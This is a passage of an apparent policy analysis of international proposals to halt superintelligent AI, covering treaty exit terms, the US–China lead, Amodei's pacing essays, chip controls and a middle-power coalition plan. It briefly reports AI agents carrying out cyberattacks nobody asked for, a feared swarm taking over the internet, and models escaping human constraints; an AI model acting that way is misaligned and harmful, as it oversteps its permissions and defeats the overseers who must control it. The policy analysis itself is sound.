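Article XV lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must disable its covered chips and chip-making machines or send them abroad to a place the council approves. After it leaves, other countries can still use Protective Actions against it if it works towards ASI. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find exit terms like these in earlier treaties.

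A country that left because of the cost or the inspections might comply to avoid being attacked, but one that left to build ASI would want to keep its chips. It isn't clear what members could do if it kept them. The agreement presumes an attempt to build ASI only when someone breaks the training limits, so members might have to find other evidence or wait for a forbidden training run to begin.

North Korea was the first country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see sites that might reveal undeclared plutonium, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors. The following month it said it would be out within a day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The other members never agreed on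 whether this was valid. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Article XV would probably have changed very little in North Korea's case. North Korea cut its three months' notice to one day, so it would not have waited twelve months, and it expelled inspectors, so it would not have let them dismantle its reactor. The remaining option would have been force, which the United States had already considered and avoided in 1994. However, no other country had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 2025, although the treaty made leaving easy. Most members of a halt might also stay without harsh exit terms, which are meant for any member that would otherwise leave.

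Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that need less cooperation from the quitter. For example, the United States and China could install off switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would be quick, but a false alarm or a hacker could do enormous damage. In a crisis, each side might use its switches for fear that the other was about to remove them from its data centres.

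Another option is to build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. This seems safer, because nobody has to attack anything and members can renew a licence they withheld by mistake. But a member might threaten to withhold a licence in an unrelated trade dispute. The licensing controls would also have to withstand tampering by a government that had the chips in its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop.

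Members could also keep their most important chips in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner quit. But the host would need to defy a great power, which few countries are willing to do.

Harsh exit terms could put countries off joining. A government that isn't sure ASI is dangerous may want to be able to change its mind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, partly because Italy and West Germany objected to a permanent one. But harsh terms also make joining safer, since a government has more reason to stop its own projects if its rivals can't leave with working chips. Countries with few chips would give up little by accepting harsh terms. The United States and China would give up the most, but each would also gain the most from binding the other.

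A fixed first term of perhaps five years might make joining easier. It would also give every member a date by which to prepare for a race.

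## Would a halt hold if only one of the United States and China joined?

The MIRI agreement assumes that the United States and China would lead it together. Most of its measures against holdouts would be much weaker against either country, since both have nuclear weapons, huge economies and AI companies at or near the frontier.

A halt by the United States alone would probably last about as long as its lead over China, which most estimates put at several months. A halt by China alone would not delay ASI directly, because American companies are ahead and would carry on. Either halt could still be useful as a first step in negotiations. But denying China chips, the most obvious way to make an American halt last longer, also makes the halt look like a plan to keep China behind.

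### How long is the American lead?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They based this on a comparison of models by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and added that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from artificial superintelligence.

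China still looks about six months behind the United States in AI. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI czar, guessed that it was "three to six months" behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anthropic put the gap at several months or more in May 2026. Other measures suggest a smaller gap. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found the best American models only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese ones in overall performance. The article also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who thought that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 had come close to the American frontier that summer.

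A 2.7% gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in months, because the last few points on a test can take the longest to gain. Such comparisons also rely mainly on released models, and companies often use stronger ones internally first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes the more basic objection that a country can lead in solving mathematics problems and be behind in robotics, cyber defence or getting AI into its factories. The lead that matters for a halt is in the abilities that bring ASI closer, such as doing AI research, and no public test measures those well.

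Chinese companies' rate of progress might also change once the United States stopped. So far they have been able to read about American companies' ideas and learn from their models. They could catch up in six months and then slow down, because they would have to find the next improvements themselves. But if AI systems were doing most of the research by then, a developer that caught up could move ahead very quickly.

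The estimate of a couple of years for a joint halt is less worrying because Scher and colleagues expect a coalition of both countries, which could cut off other countries' chip supply, to bring in or suppress nearly everyone else. The six-month estimate is why a halt by a single great power looks so fragile.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a slowdown that relies on this lead. He gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet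 within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models rather than halt, but to take enough time to make each one safe. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, those in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

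As Bauschard summarises the argument, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects move ahead. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Amodei expected such measures, if done well, to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026).

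In November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and supports three bills in Congress: the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

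If progress is steady, the leading country can delay by as much as its lead without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is two years from a dangerous system at its present pace, and China is six months behind and moving just as fast. China would get there in 30 months, so the United States could delay by up to six months without being second. It could do this by stopping completely for six months or by working at 80% of its normal speed throughout.

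Denying China chips would slow it down. At half the pace, China would need 60 months, and the United States would have 36 months to spare.

| American lead | China's pace from now on | Longest delay before China gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Unchanged | 3 months |
| 6 months | Unchanged | 6 months |
| 6 months | Three-quarters | 16 months |
| 6 months | Half | 3 years |
| 12 months | Half | 4 years |
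| 6 months | One-fifth | 10½ years |

On these assumptions, the extra year or two Amodei hopes for is more than the present lead allows. To get it, the United States would have to slow China to between 63% and 83% of its current pace. That may be possible. Rhodium Group's figures suggest firm enforcement would roughly halve the computing power Chinese firms have in 2027, though their progress might slow by much more or much less than half. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, much of the extra lead would come too late to help.

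Amodei's modest slowdown could work even if China refused to join, because his waiting period might fit narrowly within the current US lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

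A halt could not hold for decades if only one of the two countries joined. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Judging by the last row of the table, a ten-year halt without China would require the United States to hold China to about a fifth of its present pace throughout, while China did everything it could to become self-sufficient in chips.

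### Why Beijing calls it containment

China's government responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. Asked about it at a press conference, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

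According to Global Times, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, while rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. Stan describes the ministry's statement as a response to the essay, but the ministry was objecting to American policy in general, which Amodei then asked Washington to tighten.

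Several Chinese experts accused Amodei of contradicting himself. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told Global Times that Amodei admits a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but also wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that no company would really slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

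These experts were speaking to a state-run newspaper, so they probably don't represent the full range of opinion in China. But people outside China have raised the same problem. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that an obvious question from Beijing's side was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

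Bauschard worries that China might do something worse than refuse to join, because an overwhelming American lead could make it think it was running out of time to act. If so, a longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down but might also make a confrontation, for instance over Taiwan, more likely.

Amodei could reply that some cooperation doesn't require equality. Two rivals can warn each other about accidents, or agree to keep AI out of nuclear command, while each still tries to stay ahead. He would be right, and such cooperation may be all his plan needs from China at first. But a halt would require much more from China, which would have to stop trying to catch up. If the chip controls stayed in place, China would be giving up its own programme while its rival kept better chips and models.

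If the United States lifted its chip export controls during an American pause, Chinese companies could buy the chips they needed to overtake the United States, which would probably force it to end the pause sooner. Keeping the controls gives the United States more time to halt, but weakens its case for asking China to join.

### Offering to lift the controls

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib suggest using the controls as a bargaining tool. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), they argue that China will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. To get a deal, which their subtitle describes as trading "throttling for pacing", they say the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless both countries are bound.

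Some invented numbers illustrate the difference from Amodei's plan. Suppose China values an open race at 40, a race under tight chip controls at 20, a mutual deal that lifts the controls at 30, and a deal that leaves them in place at 15. Without a threat, China prefers an open race (40) to a deal without controls (30). If the United States threatens to apply the controls unless China agrees, China prefers that deal (30) to a race under controls (20). But if the United States intends to apply the controls in either case, China prefers racing (20) to a deal (15), so the threat works only if China can avoid the controls by agreeing.

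A halt suits this bargain better than a slowdown. If both countries kept developing AI, selling China chips would help it catch up, so an American government would always have a reason to refuse. Under the MIRI agreement, both countries would face the same limit on training and inspectors would monitor the chips, so the United States could supply them with less risk. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, but it is also a large part of what the agreement offers China.

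Beijing would still have to believe that the controls would end. American policy on chips changed several times in 2025 alone, and Iran got little lasting benefit from the sanctions relief it was promised. Congress could make this harder by writing the controls into law, as the bills that Amodei supports might do. A president may not be able to bargain away restrictions that only Congress can remove. If the law also suspended the controls once China joined a verified halt, both the threat to keep them and the offer to lift them would be more believable.

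NATO tried something similar in the Cold War. In December 1979 it announced it would put 572 new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, but offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union, which had already begun deploying its own. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first NATO missiles arrived in late 1983. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap the whole class of missiles and allow inspections.

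A threat combined with a real offer can produce a mutual deal between enemies. But this one took eight years, and it probably also needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In the winter of 1983, one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. If the lead in AI lasts six months, the two countries would have to bargain much faster.

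### Pausing before the talks

Lifland's preferred plan is for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing the race, while finding ways to slow China down.

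A country that stops its own companies first is harder to accuse of wanting only others to stop. The United States could also limit its losses by ending the pause before its lead was gone. If the lead is six months, a three-month pause would use up half of it.

American companies have so far done too little to send this message. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Anthropic has delayed a large training run by six weeks, which Lifland estimates would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Beijing could easily see such pauses as business decisions, and has no way to check them.

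Past attempts to lead by example have had mixed results. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. But both men feared losing track of these weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart, so Gorbachev already had reason to make the cuts Bush was asking for.

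In a less encouraging case, President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspections, so neither side could show that it had stopped.

Both cases suggest that an American pause would help only if Chinese inspectors could see it and Chinese leaders were already worried. If neither were true, the pause would mostly give Chinese companies time to catch up.

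### If China halted and the United States did not

If the United States refused to join and only China halted, the world would gain no time directly, because the United States is ahead and would have been first to build the AI that the halt is meant to prevent anyway. A halt by the United States alone would gain the world as much time as its lead over China lasts.

A Chinese halt could still help by changing the debate in Washington, where officials defend fast development mainly by pointing to China. If Chinese companies really had stopped, the American lead would grow every month, and by Amodei's rule the United States could slow down as much as it liked. But it wouldn't have to, and American companies would profit in the short term from losing their cheapest competitors.

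Gorbachev tried a one-sided halt in August 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it wanted to test new weapons and partly because it saw the offer as propaganda. The Soviet Union extended its moratorium several times, then resumed testing in February 1987. The moratorium still won some support in the US Congress. While it was in force, the Soviet Union also let American scientists set up instruments near its main test site, which helped to show that outsiders could detect secret tests. The United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

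If setting an example did not persuade the United States to join, China could try pressure. Its best tool is probably its control over rare earth exports. Rules it announced in October 2025, then suspended in that autumn's trade truce, would have required case-by-case approval for exports used to make the most advanced chips and for some military AI. China could also threaten Taiwan's chip factories or, as MAIM envisages, sabotage American data centres, but either would risk a war between nuclear powers.

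A mineral embargo would hurt American AI but probably not stop it. Chipmakers use fairly small amounts of rare earths, so they could rely on stockpiles for some time, and the United States is paying companies to mine and process its own. Washington would also retaliate. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in June 2026 of retaliation against anyone who tried to "weaponise supply chains". Some American analysts want both countries to stop using such tools. Asia Society's *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition* recommends reciprocal limits on restricting critical minerals, which would make trade steadier but leave China with less to bargain with.

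China would therefore need its own reasons to stop. In the simple two-country race described earlier, a state facing a determined rival is always better off racing, because it faces the same danger whether or not it races. That changes if a second racer adds to the danger, for example by making the leader hurry. Suppose China thought that racing would give it a 10% chance of winning but add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. It would then do better to stop if it considered the catastrophe more than five times as bad as winning was good. If it thought its chance of winning was 40%, the catastrophe would have to be more than twenty times as bad.

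China has more reason to halt alone if it expects to lose the AI race, but it currently has grounds for confidence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has said that China could catch up with American developers as soon as this year, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

The Chinese Communist Party might also restrain AI to protect its control over the country. It has stopped profitable industries before, such as private tutoring in 2021, and could enforce a domestic halt more easily than most governments. But the halt would last only while the Party considered its own AI a greater threat than America's.

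### Where the two governments stand

The American government opposes a halt. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi reports Johnson's remarks and also Bessent's view that companies should answer for what they create but that the country must stay ahead. In June, Bessent had said that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead.

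Congress may become more open to slowing AI development. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. Any bill would still need Trump's signature. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September encourages outside evaluation but doesn't stop them from training larger models.

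Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit that month, and the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, along with steps to encourage further cooperation. Some analysts had hoped for more from the meeting. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to discuss a slower pace in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Atlantic Council, another think tank, advised readers in the title of a piece not to count on the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to count them out either.

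The hotline could be useful even though it limits nothing. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. The hotline also gives officials on both sides some practice in talking about dangerous AI, which any later agreement would need.

China's government has talked more about the dangers of AI, but has not offered to stop developing it. Xi has called for a global framework to govern AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage its risks. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human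 survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Qiushi is unlikely to have printed this if the Party's leaders found it unacceptable, so at least some of them probably take the danger seriously. But a government can worry about AI and still race to build it, just as Amodei shares the worry and runs one of the leading AI companies. Chinese officials have also asked for cooperation, but in terms general enough to fit almost any agreement, including one that limited only the leading country.

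### Could verification replace trust?

Supporters of a deal say the two governments don't need to trust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools could let each country check that the other was following the rules, as such tools did in nuclear arms control. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its talks with China to start preparing for verification.

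The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is good evidence for this view. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The two governments did not much trust each other when they signed the treaty, so they relied on inspections instead.

Verification helps only with a government that would stop if it knew its rival had stopped. Johnson's objection fits this case, at least on its face, because he said a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China, which is much less true if China has to stop as well. Trump's objection is different, because if whoever wins AI wins everything, a government that expects to win has little reason to accept a tie, however good the inspections are.

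This is why people who think a deal is unlikely and people who say it needs no trust can both be right. With present leaders, a mutual halt looks unlikely in the next year or two, mainly because neither government seems to want one enough. That could change quickly after a serious accident, or with clearer evidence that neither side can control what it is building.

If leaders did change their minds, they would probably be short of time. Chips with reliable built-in controls are probably still years away, and even simple inspections require trained staff, lists of data centres and agreement about what inspectors may see. The two governments could not do much of this work within a six-month lead, but they could start now without agreeing to halt anything. If the inspections were ready when a pause began, the United States could find out within weeks whether China had stopped too, while the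 United States still had most of its lead.

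## Could other countries impose a halt on both the United States and China?

If neither superpower wants to halt AI development, other countries could try to force them to. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and others have large markets, and a few of them make products that are essential for building advanced AI chips. But most of them also rely on the United States for protection or technology. A coalition of these countries could make the AI race more expensive, and might persuade one superpower to stop if it already wanted a way to do so. The coalition probably couldn't stop the two governments if both expected to win.

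### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

The most detailed plan of this kind is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, published it in late 2025.

The plan builds on their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which predicts that a race between superpowers will end with one of them dominating the world, humans losing control of AI, or the losing side starting a major war. A middle power has little chance of winning that race and can't stop it alone. It could ally with a superpower and hope for the best, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war. If each of those had an independent 50% chance,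 the wager would have a one in eight chance of succeeding. Even if it succeeded, the superpower could later turn on the middle power, which could do nothing to stop it.

Alternatively, middle powers could act together. Once their agreement took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also publish red lines for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to strike in self-defence, though most lawyers would consider such a strike preventive and therefore illegal.

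An outsider could avoid the penalties by accepting inspections. Amadori and colleagues suggest a verification system like the one in Articles IV to IX of the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The two plans fit together because Amadori and colleagues describe how to push countries into the kind of halt that the agreement sets out.

At each step, every member would impose the same penalty at the same time, so a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its retaliation over all of them. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, lets members act against an outsider but doesn't require them to. MIRI thinks a halt can work without every country, but only if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. It is hard to see how a coalition could do that without the United States.

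### The 20% thresholds

The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments don't have to confront a superpower, but they can show each other that they are willing to act. A small country acting alone would mostly hurt itself by putting an embargo on the United States. Amadori and colleagues think 20% is high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without a superpower signing.

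The European Union and India together would narrowly pass both thresholds for imposing a halt. On IMF and UN estimates for 2025, the EU has about 18% of world GDP at market exchange rates and 5% of world population, while India has about 4% and 18%. If any one of Germany, France or Italy stayed out, the rest would fall below 20% of world GDP.

| Grouping | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | What it lacks |
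|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | Both |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Nothing |
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | Population |
| The same six plus India | 34% | 27% | Nothing |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | GDP |

Rich democracies would easily meet the GDP condition but have far too few people. Without India, they would need nearly 900 million more people, which exceeds the combined population of Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria. So India nearly has a veto over whether the agreement starts.

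Countries whose support is needed for a halt could demand a lot in return. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only when it covered 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join, the treaty needed Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. India could ask for at least as much to join a halt. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that India, South Korea and Singapore tend to delay, hedge and align selectively on AI to keep their options open. Governments that do this would probably be among the last to sign.

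The thresholds also do not account for chip production. A coalition of the EU and India would include the Dutch company ASML, but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory makers.

### What middle powers could withhold

A chip cutoff could hurt the United States too, since its chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. But the countries with the most leverage would also risk the most by using it.

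| Who | What it could withhold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, parts and engineers | Light sources that ASML builds in California; NATO |
| Taiwan | Most advanced chip manufacturing | American weapons and the hope of American help against China; American chipmaking tools and design software |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | About 28,500 American troops and American nuclear protection; its own chip factories in China |
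| Japan | Specialised chemicals and chipmaking equipment | About 55,000 American troops and American nuclear protection |
| EU as a whole | A market of 450 million people | American cloud services, natural gas and weapons |
| India | A huge market and many software engineers | American customers and technology; Chinese components |

Taiwan has by far the most leverage but is the least able to use it. If it stopped supplying Nvidia, new AI chips would soon become scarce in the United States, even though TSMC now makes some in Arizona. But that would give the United States, Taiwan's only real protector, a reason to abandon it.

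The Netherlands would be safer, but a ban on ASML's machines would take longer to work because it would mostly affect future factories. The United States could respond by stopping ASML's California plant from shipping light sources, and then nobody would get new machines. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

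The cutoff would also hurt the United States much more than China, even if the coalition treated both countries alike. China already faces restrictions on buying Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, and it is building its own supply chain. The United States has never had to do without those machines or chips. Washington would therefore probably conclude that the plan was helping China, even if that was not the intent.

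### Would a superpower give in?

A critic of the plan on the forum LessWrong objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought ASI was two to five years away, they would accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori called the objection reasonable and said it was why the plan included stronger measures than trade restrictions. Amadori would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any penalties.

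Trade figures support the critic. The United States sells about $750 billion of goods and services a year to the EU and India, or roughly 2.5% of its GDP. It would not lose all of that income, because some companies would find other customers, but shortages of imported parts could add to the damage. Past sanctions that forced a major change of policy cost their targets about 5.5% of national income on average. Even if every other country stopped buying from the United States, it would lose exports worth only about 11% of GDP, while China would lose about 20% in the same situation. A government that thought it had a good chance of getting ASI, and valued ASI at several years' GDP, could decide to bear either loss.

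The coalition's task would be easier if one superpower had already stopped. In the two-country race described earlier, winning is worth 1 and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe worth −1. If a state's rival has stopped, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and stopping is worth 0.50, so any penalty above 0.20 would make it stop. If its rival is racing, the state faces the same risk either way, but racing gives it half of an 85% chance of a safe win, or 0.425, so the penalty must exceed 0.425, about twice as much as in the first case.

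Amadori and colleagues hope for a change of this kind. As the coalition grew, each superpower would see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that whichever stayed out would be almost completely isolated. China seems likelier to join first, since it is behind in the race and a joint halt would bind the country that is ahead. If China joined the EU and India, the three would have nearly 40% of world GDP and most of the world's rare earth processing. The coalition might then have enough power to make the United States reconsider. But European governments would be siding with China against the country that protects them, and several would probably leave the coalition instead.

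This is also far from the situation today. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium currently serves a superpower's own interest only under limited conditions, though they see signs of change. A penalty from middle powers could widen those conditions somewhat, but it would have very little effect on a government that didn't already have doubts.

### Could Washington pick members off?

The same critic pointed out that the United States could press coalition members one at a time and reward those that left early, so it wouldn't have to retaliate against the whole coalition.

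Countries trying to impose a halt on the United States might each make a separate deal with it, roughly as happened over tariffs in 2025. The United States threatened most of its trading partners at once, but Britain, Japan, the EU and South Korea each negotiated their own terms instead of retaliating together, even though all of them were rich and they broadly agreed on the issue. Canada would be in a much weaker position than any of them because it sends most of its exports to the United States. An embargo could hurt Canada more than it hurt the United States.

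Amadori conceded that the first version of the plan had not dealt with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These might work on a small country but would be hard to make large enough for others, since the United States alone has about 26% of world GDP and the EU and India together have 22%. Penalties for leaving would also discourage countries from joining, as harsh exit terms do in the MIRI agreement. Leicht mainly objects that the plan is an all-in strategy with no off-ramps, which offers any member great rewards for defecting. He calls it an "impossible sell".

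Sharing the losses might work better than punishing defectors. Suppose the United States threatens a member that has 2% of world GDP with losses worth 3% of that member's own GDP. If the other members have 20% of world GDP, they could repay the whole loss with 0.3% of theirs. Compensation gets harder as the United States threatens more members, and nobody is left to pay if it threatens all of them, though that would also cost the United States much more. EU members have often argued for months over much smaller sums, which suggests that an agreement to share losses may be hard to reach.

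Amadori's second reply is that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to bribe leaders who thought that, even in the best case, a superpower with ASI would effectively abolish their state. That seems right, and the plan would look much stronger if most members believed this, but few leaders do. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers don't grasp how far and how fast AI is advancing. A government that did grasp this might draw a different conclusion. If it feared domination more than extinction, it could build nuclear weapons or try to become the winner's closest ally.

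Amadori's remaining reply is that if ASI came soon, economic penalties might slow the superpowers down while middle powers got more serious about military deterrence, which Amadori thinks has a good chance of working. This is the least convincing of the three replies. France has a few hundred nuclear warheads and could reach either superpower, but a French president would have to threaten a nuclear war over American data centres. Britain's submarines carry missiles from a pool that the United States maintains. India's missiles can reach China but not the American mainland. Middle powers could more plausibly threaten sabotage, which usually delays a project without ending it.

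These replies might hold a coalition together for some years against a superpower that was unsure about ASI, but they don't answer the critic's case, in which the superpower believes it is close to ASI. The plan more or less accepts this. It says that even complete economic isolation may fail by then, and that a great deal depends on starting early. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, so starting early may mean starting now.

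### The risk of escalation

Published red lines would make a superpower less likely to start a confrontation by accident, but complying would mean backing down in public to countries that its voters or party members consider weaker. Leicht expects even the suggestion of an imposed halt to offend Americans, because foreigners would be regulating their economy without their consent.

Governments can lift tariffs and embargoes, but they cannot reverse all of their effects. An American government that had once lost its supply of Taiwanese chips would spend whatever it took to avoid depending on them again, and might not want to restore its old alliances. Requiring governments to act in unison also makes mistakes harder to correct. If one government misreads a satellite picture and imposes sanctions on its own, the others can persuade it to stop, but if the agreement requires all of them to act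 on the same mistaken finding, any government that pauses to reconsider looks like it is defecting.

The superpowers could also retaliate far more forcefully than any other holdout. The United States could withdraw troops, intelligence, payment services or weapons, while China could cut off minerals. The worst danger is probably that an ally would lose American protection. If Taiwan joined an embargo and the United States stopped defending it, China might see its best chance to invade. South Korea would face a similar risk from North Korea.

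Members would consider using the claimed right of self-defence only when they thought ASI was close and everything else had failed, which would leave little time for talks. A middle power that attacked a superpower's data centre would also start a war it was bound to lose. The superpower knows this, so the threat may not deter it, and members would then have to carry out the threat or abandon it. The coalition might be safer without this clause.

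### What governments did in 2026

No government appears to have endorsed the middle-power agreement, though several groups of governments have called for more control over AI. The call closest to the plan, made in September, is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". These thresholds resemble red lines, but the proposed response to crossing one is a meeting of states.

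The first published list had leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Those 20 countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population. Adding the rest of the EU would raise those shares to 25% and 9%. Even if all of these countries wanted the middle-power agreement, they would fall well short on population. India had not signed. Neither had Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so the Netherlands was the only main chip-industry supplier on the list.

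President Trump responded at the UN that week by rejecting any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that countries shut out of their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements, which they could do without a treaty. He also wants every country to halt the most dangerous work, in particular AI that improves itself. Shutting a company out is a much smaller step than an embargo on its country. It would hurt American companies mostly through lost sales, and a government could defend it as ordinary product safety.

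Singapore signed the call, but its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN five days later that it was "too late to call for a halt". He cited the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that AI companies stood to make (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He suggested a framework convention instead, a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the details for later. The UN's climate treaty began this way in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol followed five years later. A halt that took that long would probably come too late for anyone who wants one.

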